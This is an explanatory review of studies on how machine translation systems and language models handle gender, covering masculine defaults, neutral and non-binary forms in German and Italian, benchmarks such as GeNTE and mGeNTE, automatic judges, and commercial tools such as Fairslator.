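Lardelli and colleagues measured how machine translation into German handles gender by default. They took 115 nouns for people, such as "counsellor" and "donor", from a volunteer-maintained dictionary of inclusive German. They then had Google Translate, DeepL, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four downloadable models translate the English equivalents.

When the systems translated a singular noun on its own, they used the masculine 93 to 96 per cent of the time. Feminine forms made up 2 to 4 per cent, usually for jobs like secretary and kindergarten teacher. Neutral words and forms with a gender star were even rarer. Neutral words were more common in the plural, at 4 to 8 per cent, because German has more of them there, such as "Praktizierende" for "practitioners".

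The researchers also put the nouns into real passages from Wikipedia and the European Parliament, and tested the two systems that had produced the most non-masculine forms, DeepL and GPT-3.5. The two systems still translated about 85 per cent of the nouns as masculine. Nearly all the other translations were words that are already neutral in ordinary German, such as "Reisende" (travellers) and "Angehörige" (relatives), so there was little attempt at inclusive wording even here.

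The default is at least as strong in Italian. In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*, Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024) gave Amazon Translate, DeepL and GPT-4 English sentences about people of unknown gender and checked 200 translations from each by hand. About 97 per cent contained only gendered forms for people, mostly masculine. The few neutral translations were accidental. For example, "We have addressed" became "abbiamo affrontato", which shows no gender, whereas the European Parliament's own Italian version has the masculine "ci siamo occupati".

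GPT-4 did far better when the researchers included three examples of neutral translations in the prompt. Between 65 and 70 per cent of its translations were then entirely neutral, and about 15 per cent more were partly neutral. Examples that used different nouns from the test worked almost as well, so the model was not merely copying the wording.

Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) found the masculine default in translations from English into Greek, German and Spanish. Dutch was the main exception, which makes sense because some Dutch job titles already have neutral alternatives. Asking for alternative translations produced more varied and more neutral results in all four languages.

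### When the source does give a gender

A German translation of "The doctor called her students" that didn't use "Ärztin" would drop information from the original. Frenda and colleagues therefore require a system to write neutrally when someone's gender is unknown or irrelevant, and to keep the gender when it is known or relevant.

Some models fail on both counts. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of English sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A model passes only if it writes the feminine "bibliotecaria" for "she" and the masculine "bibliotecario" for "he", so it can't score points by always translating "librarian" as a woman. The researchers also replaced the pronouns with "they" and counted which gender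 the models chose.

They tested three related models with seven billion parameters each. Llama 2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on multilingual text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further on translation instructions.

| Model | Both sentences of a pair correct | Masculine when the source has "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 12.3% | 85.6% |
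| TowerInstruct | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Training on more translated text made no difference, but training to follow instructions improved both results. The improvement was partly a trade-off between women and men. TowerInstruct recognised women correctly in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for Llama 2, but its accuracy for men was 73 per cent, compared with Llama 2's 81 per cent. These models are small and old, but ChatGPT still made such mistakes in September 2025, when it translated a male housekeeper as "la governante" and a female farmer as "il contadino".

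Language models asked for inclusive wording can use it where it does not apply. *FairTranslate* (2025), which tested four models on translation from English into French, had to add an instruction to use the ordinary feminine or masculine in such cases. Without it, the models put every sentence into neutral wording because the request mentioned it.

### GeNTE and mGeNTE

A useful test therefore has to include both sentences that specify a person's gender and sentences that don't. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2023) introduced GeNTE, a set of 1,500 sentences from the European Parliament for translation from English into Italian. In half of them the English gives no gender, while in the other half a word such as "he", "her" or "Mrs" does. Each sentence has two Italian reference translations, the Parliament's own gendered version and a neutral one by a professional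 translator.

*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) extended the set to German, Spanish and Greek, creating mGeNTE. It again has 1,500 sentences for each language pair, half ambiguous and half explicit, or 6,000 in all. Men greatly outnumber women in the Parliament's texts, so the researchers balanced the explicit half by changing some references to men into references to women. They also edited sentences that mention several people so that each needs only one kind of form. This makes scoring simpler, but a real sentence can easily mention both a named woman and a group of unknown citizens.

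One of the ambiguous sentences begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". The gendered German version uses "Die Rentner", and the neutral versions use "Die Menschen in Rente", "Die Personen im Ruhestand" and "Pensionierte Menschen". There are three neutral versions because the sentence is one of 200 that three translators rewrote independently. Their solutions were identical in only 9 per cent of cases in German, 11 per cent in Spanish, 14 per cent in Italian and 15 per cent in Greek.

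The researchers also marked every gendered word in the target sentences. The ambiguous half contains 2,141 such words in Italian, 1,974 in Spanish, 1,691 in Greek and 1,331 in German, so a neutral translation has to avoid, on average, almost three gendered words per sentence in Italian but fewer than two in German.

Savoldi and colleagues tested five models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 14B. Each model first had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it accordingly. The request always contained these rules and four examples. Some runs also included a system prompt, detailed advice on neutral wording, or both.

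The models labelled sentences well, with average scores from 0.88 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. They also reliably used the right gender when translating the explicit sentences. They were much worse at writing neutral translations, and many wrote a gendered translation after labelling the sentence neutral. In many cases the translation matched a "neutral" label less than half the time.

Qwen was the best model overall. Llama 3.3 came next for Spanish and Italian, and Phi for German and Greek, although Phi is only a fifth of the size of the two largest models. The models produced the fewest correct neutral translations in Greek and Italian. This is unsurprising for Greek, which they also translate less well in general. But their general quality in Italian was as high as in Spanish, and Spanish has nearly as many gendered words, so the number of gendered words can explain only part of Italian's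 weak result. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that German may benefit from the wider use of inclusive language, which would give models more examples to learn from.

The system prompt and the advice together gave the best results, and the large models gained most from them. Without either, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

To find out why a correct label did not lead to a neutral translation, the researchers examined which parts of the request had influenced Qwen's output. They gave each token i of the request a score:

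s(i) = |eᵢ · ∂L/∂eᵢ|

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and L is the sum of the model's scores for the tokens in its output (either the label or the whole translation). The derivative measures how much L would change if eᵢ changed slightly. A high score for an input token means that it mattered for the output.

The label depended mainly on the rules at the start of the request and hardly on the English sentence. Qwen apparently checked for words like "he" and "her" and labeled the sentence neutral if it found none. The translation depended more on the advice and the neutral examples. The label "neutral" had about the same influence whether the translation came out neutral or gendered, so it did little to steer the translation. A user is therefore better off giving a model good examples of neutral sentences than first asking it whether a neutral translation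 is appropriate.

### How researchers score neutrality

The usual automatic scores for translation are of little help in measuring gender neutrality. BLEU, the best-known one, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. Choosing between "die Rentner" and "die Menschen in Rente" changes only a few words of a long sentence, so a masculine translation can score almost as high as a neutral one. A good neutral translation may even score lower, because its wording probably differs from the reference.

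Wróblewska and Żuk confirmed this for translation from English into Polish. People rated the translations with the highest BLEU scores as far more complete than those with the lowest (4.05 against 1.33), but inclusivity did not follow the same pattern, so the researchers conclude that it is a separate dimension of quality. They also found that training a model to write inclusively did not make its translations worse in other respects.

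GeNTE originally used a classifier that labels an Italian sentence as neutral or gendered without comparing it with a reference. The classifier does not check meaning, so "Sono triste" (I am sad) would count as a successful neutral translation of "I am happy". It also gives the whole sentence one label, even if the translation has neutralised only two of three nouns.

A large language model can do the same job in more detail. In *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation*, Piergentili (2025) tested five models as judges in several languages. All of them were more accurate when they marked each phrase about people as masculine, feminine or neutral before judging the whole sentence. The judge in the mGeNTE study works this way and also checks whether the English justifies any gender it finds.

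Savoldi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's and Qwen's judgements of 1,000 translations against human labels. GPT-4o matched the labels in 92 per cent of cases, ranging from 96 per cent in Spanish to 89 per cent in German and Greek, and Qwen matched them in 85 per cent. GPT-4 did much worse in the study by Lardelli and colleagues, recognising only 3 of 26 neutral German words, but unlike GPT-4o it had no detailed instructions or examples.

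The scoring rules make the results less useful in practice. The models must avoid paired forms, and the judge accepts a masculine or feminine phrase only if the English source specifies that gender. A translation with "Rentnerinnen und Rentner" would therefore count as a failure, although a German ministry would gladly accept it because the paired form satisfies both the Equality Act and the spelling rules.

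### New endings

Some users want a translation that visibly includes non-binary people rather than one with neutral wording. Piergentili and colleagues built Neo-GATE to test such translations. It consists of 841 Italian sentences with gaps that can be filled with the schwa, the asterisk or any other form, so the same sentences can test each one.

Mainardi and colleagues later used the same score for rewriting. It is the share of expected words that appear in the output times the share of those words with the right ending. The first share is necessary because a program may choose a synonym that the test doesn't list, whose ending can't be checked automatically. Language models could produce these endings but often applied them inconsistently, while ordinary translation programs lack the flexibility to produce them.

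Machine translation into French shows a similar weakness. In *FairTranslate*, all four language models translated sentences about men best and sentences that called for inclusive forms worst. But the test sentences follow a limited number of templates, and the study relies on BLEU and a similar general score, which measure inclusivity poorly.

### From Italian into German

These tests start from English, where most nouns for people have no gender. Authorities in South Tyrol have to translate between Italian and German, and their source texts may already contain inclusive forms. Di Natale and colleagues tested how the form in the Italian source affects the German translation.

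The study used 272 Italian sentences from laws and administrative texts, each with one expression for a person rewritten using one of twelve strategies. Seven strategies, which the study calls binary, name women and men. The other five, which it calls non-binary, use neutral words, signs or new endings. The rest of each sentence stayed the same, often with masculine nouns, as happens when an official revises only part of a text.

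Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, translated the sentences with instructions to write non-binary German. V3 answers at once, whereas R1 first writes out a chain of reasoning. A human annotator then checked whether the German for the altered expression was non-binary.

| Italian expression | Example | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired form | il lavoratore o la lavoratrice | 50% | 75% |
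| Paired form sharing an adjective | le studentesse e gli studenti universitari | 30% | 70% |
| Paired form with slash | un collaboratore / una collaboratrice | 30% | 60% |
| Two articles, one noun | una o un paziente | 25% | 60% |
| Two articles with slash, one noun | un/una rappresentante | 45% | 60% |
| Shortened pair | alunno/a | 45% | 55% |
| Paired pronouns | lei/lui | 85% | 90% |
| Noun with one form, no gendered article | paziente | 37% | 80% |
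| Noun with fixed gender | vittima | 67% | 78% |
| Collective noun | cittadinanza | 80% | 84% |
| Schwa | lə lavoratorə | 43% | 83% |
| Asterisk | lavorator\* | 70% | 90% |

When the Italian was binary, V3 translated it into non-binary German in 44.3 per cent of cases and R1 in 67.1 per cent. When the Italian was already non-binary, the rates were 57.6 and 82.6 per cent. Each row of the table is based on only 20 to 30 sentences, so differences of five or ten points between rows mean little. The advantage of reasoning is more reliable, since R1 did better in all twelve rows.

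R1, the reasoning model, improved on V3 mostly by moving further from the Italian wording. For "il revisore o la revisora unica" (the sole auditor), V3 wrote out both genders at length, while R1 wrote "die revisionsführende Person" (the person conducting the audit). Reasoning also helped a lot with words like "insegnante" (teacher), which has one form for both genders in Italian but often becomes the masculine "Lehrer" in German.

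V3 handled the schwa badly, turning one in five schwa forms into a word of a single gender and 17 per cent into German with conflicting forms. Both models translated "professionistə" (professional) as "Beruf" (profession), probably because they split the unfamiliar word into tokens and lost its ending. R1 turned 36 per cent of the schwa forms into a German form with a star or a colon, and most of the rest into neutral words.

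R1 kept 70 per cent of the Italian asterisks as gender stars, against 35 per cent for V3, and never reduced one to a single gender. But it sometimes copied the asterisk without adapting it to German. It translated "Tutt\*" (all) as "All\*", although the German star stands between two endings instead of replacing one. Other errors, such as "die Kandidat:in" with a feminine article, look just like those of human writers.

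With the reasoning model, the asterisk was as good a starting point as any of the other eleven forms, which bears on the spelling council's worry that signs inside words obstruct automatic translation. The paired forms that the council prefers did worse, but only by this study's standard, which was non-binary German. An office content with paired forms would find many of those translations acceptable.

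Reasoning did not make the translations more consistent. When the altered expression came out non-binary, the whole sentence was non-binary 87 per cent of the time with V3 and 86 per cent with R1. In the remaining cases, another noun or article still marked gender. Overall, about 44 per cent of V3's sentences and 64 per cent of R1's were non-binary throughout, so more than a third of R1's sentences still needed correction.

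The annotator's rules were strict, and both models would have scored higher by a looser standard. Both translated "sportelli per la cittadinanza" (service points for citizens) as "Bürgerservice", which the annotator counted as masculine because it contains "Bürger". Bross and Kurz found that readers take such compounds as fairly neutral. The study also counts "wer" (who) and "man" (one) as masculine, although many guides to inclusive German recommend "wer".

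Finally, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.1 judge all 544 translations. Each model's judgements differed from the human annotator's on 12 per cent of them, mostly on the same sentences, so reasoning did not help here either. The models rarely misjudged non-binary or binary translations, but they misjudged more than a quarter of those that used a single gender and most of those that mixed forms incoherently. About five in six of GPT-4.1's errors were on these two kinds of failed translation. A developer who relies on an automatic judge will therefore tend to overestimate the system.

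### Non-binary characters and the work of editing

GeNTE's two requirements don't cover a person who is known to be non-binary. Because that person's gender is known, neutral wording may not be enough, and neither the masculine nor the feminine is right. Manuel Lardelli examined this case in a paper in the proceedings of the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (GITT 2026), which the European Association for Machine Translation hosted in June.

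Twelve translation students in Padua worked on extracts from *Schwindel*, a German novel with a non-binary character called Delia, whose pronoun is "dey". For one extract they used a conventional machine translator, usually DeepL, and for another a chatbot, usually ChatGPT. Lardelli then analysed the raw Italian output.

The conventional translators left out the subject pronoun in about a third of the places that needed an inclusive form, which is normal in Italian and happens to hide the gender. Elsewhere they often made Delia a woman (29 per cent) or a man (12 per cent), and sometimes switched between the two within an extract. Eleven of the twelve translations translated "deren", which here means the singular "their", as a plural.

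Eleven of the twelve students had asked the chatbot for inclusive or neutral language. The chatbots used a schwa in 10 per cent of the places and an asterisk in 4 per cent, but they used feminine forms for Delia in 33 per cent and never masculine ones. Lardelli suspects that Delia's name and the love story between the characters influenced the chatbots more than the pronoun did. Object pronouns caused the most trouble, with 48 of 75 translated as feminine. Some chatbots also produced broken words, such as "fumator\*a" for "smoker", or new pronouns, such as "ley", which is half Italian and half German. The two methods were used on different extracts, so their percentages can't be compared exactly.

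Editors of conventional machine translations have to follow each character through the whole text to catch changes of gender. Editors of chatbot translations also have to repair invented forms and decide whether an evasive paraphrase suits the character. An earlier study by Lardelli found that editing machine output into inclusive language is usually faster than translating from scratch, but that translators still find it mentally demanding. Practice may reduce the strain. At the same workshop, the linguist Sofie Decock described a study in which training in non-binary language made interpreters more fluent and accurate.

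### What commercial translators offer

Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple have in recent years introduced features that change the gender or form of address in a translation, for example from "Sie" to "du". Michal Měchura lists them in the EAMT proceedings, where he also describes a similar tool of his own. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) is one paper on such features. Lardelli notes that some commercial translation systems also suggest inclusive alternatives for plural nouns, but still favour the masculine.

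Měchura's tool, Fairslator, is a plug-in for any translation program. It compares the source with the translation, looks for places where the program had to guess, and asks the user what is meant. It then rewrites the translation to match the answer. It works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish. The University of Vienna is supporting its redevelopment as open-source software.

Asking the user is the best solution when the user knows the gender of the people in the text. Someone translating an email about a particular doctor can say that she is a woman, which no model could have inferred. But each person or group can be translated as masculine or feminine, so "The doctor called the students" has four versions and a sentence about five people has 32. No single-gender version is right for a hospital rule that applies to any doctor. For such a text, the user needs neutral wording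 or a paired form, and has to instruct a chatbot or run the finished translation through a rewriting program to get it.

### Unnatural wording and lost meaning

Critics of neutral translation object that it sounds stilted and changes what the author wrote, and the research partly supports them. In the study with GPT-4, three Italian specialists rated over 60 per cent of the neutral translations produced with the best instructions as good, but 20 to 30 per cent as borderline.

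"The judges" became "l'autorità giudiziaria" (the judicial authority), which the raters accepted. "Three actors in this field" became "tre persone" (three people), which they rejected because it loses the idea that these people play a role. A "rapporteur" became "the person who wrote the report", although a rapporteur presents a report and need not have written it. The raters disagreed about changing "journalists" to "people working in journalism". One found it unacceptable because not everyone who works in journalism is a journalist, while the others mainly disliked the repetition of "people".

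Professional translators run into the same difficulty. In mGeNTE, one of the Spanish versions of the sentence about pensioners begins "Hay pensionistas que están a favor" (there are pensioners who are in favour). The source sentence is about pensioners in general, but the gender-neutral translation is only about some of them.

The masculine also changes the meaning, because "der Arzt" for an unknown doctor suggests a man, while the English leaves the gender open. Readers notice this less than an awkward paraphrase, since the sentence sounds normal. Both translations are inaccurate, and which error matters more depends on the text. In a contract, replacing "rapporteur" with a vaguer phrase could alter someone's duties, but in a news report about an unnamed doctor, adding a gender is the more serious mistake.

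The objection about style is weaker for German than for Italian, because German has ordinary neutral plurals such as "Studierende" and "Angehörige". Some of the awkwardness also comes from the models. Di Natale and colleagues noticed that the models tend to add "Person" even where a better word exists, as in "die beschäftigte Person" (the employed person) instead of "die Mitarbeitenden" or "das Personal" (the staff). Inclusive endings need not make a translated text harder to use. When Joke Daems tested translations of a certification exam for quadball referees, candidates were as fast and as successful with the inclusive versions.

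Someone who commissions a translation can avoid much of the loss of meaning by asking for a neutral word only where it means the same as the original, and for the paired form otherwise. "Die Ärztin oder der Arzt rief die Studierenden an" is longer than the English and leaves out non-binary doctors, but it keeps the meaning "doctor".
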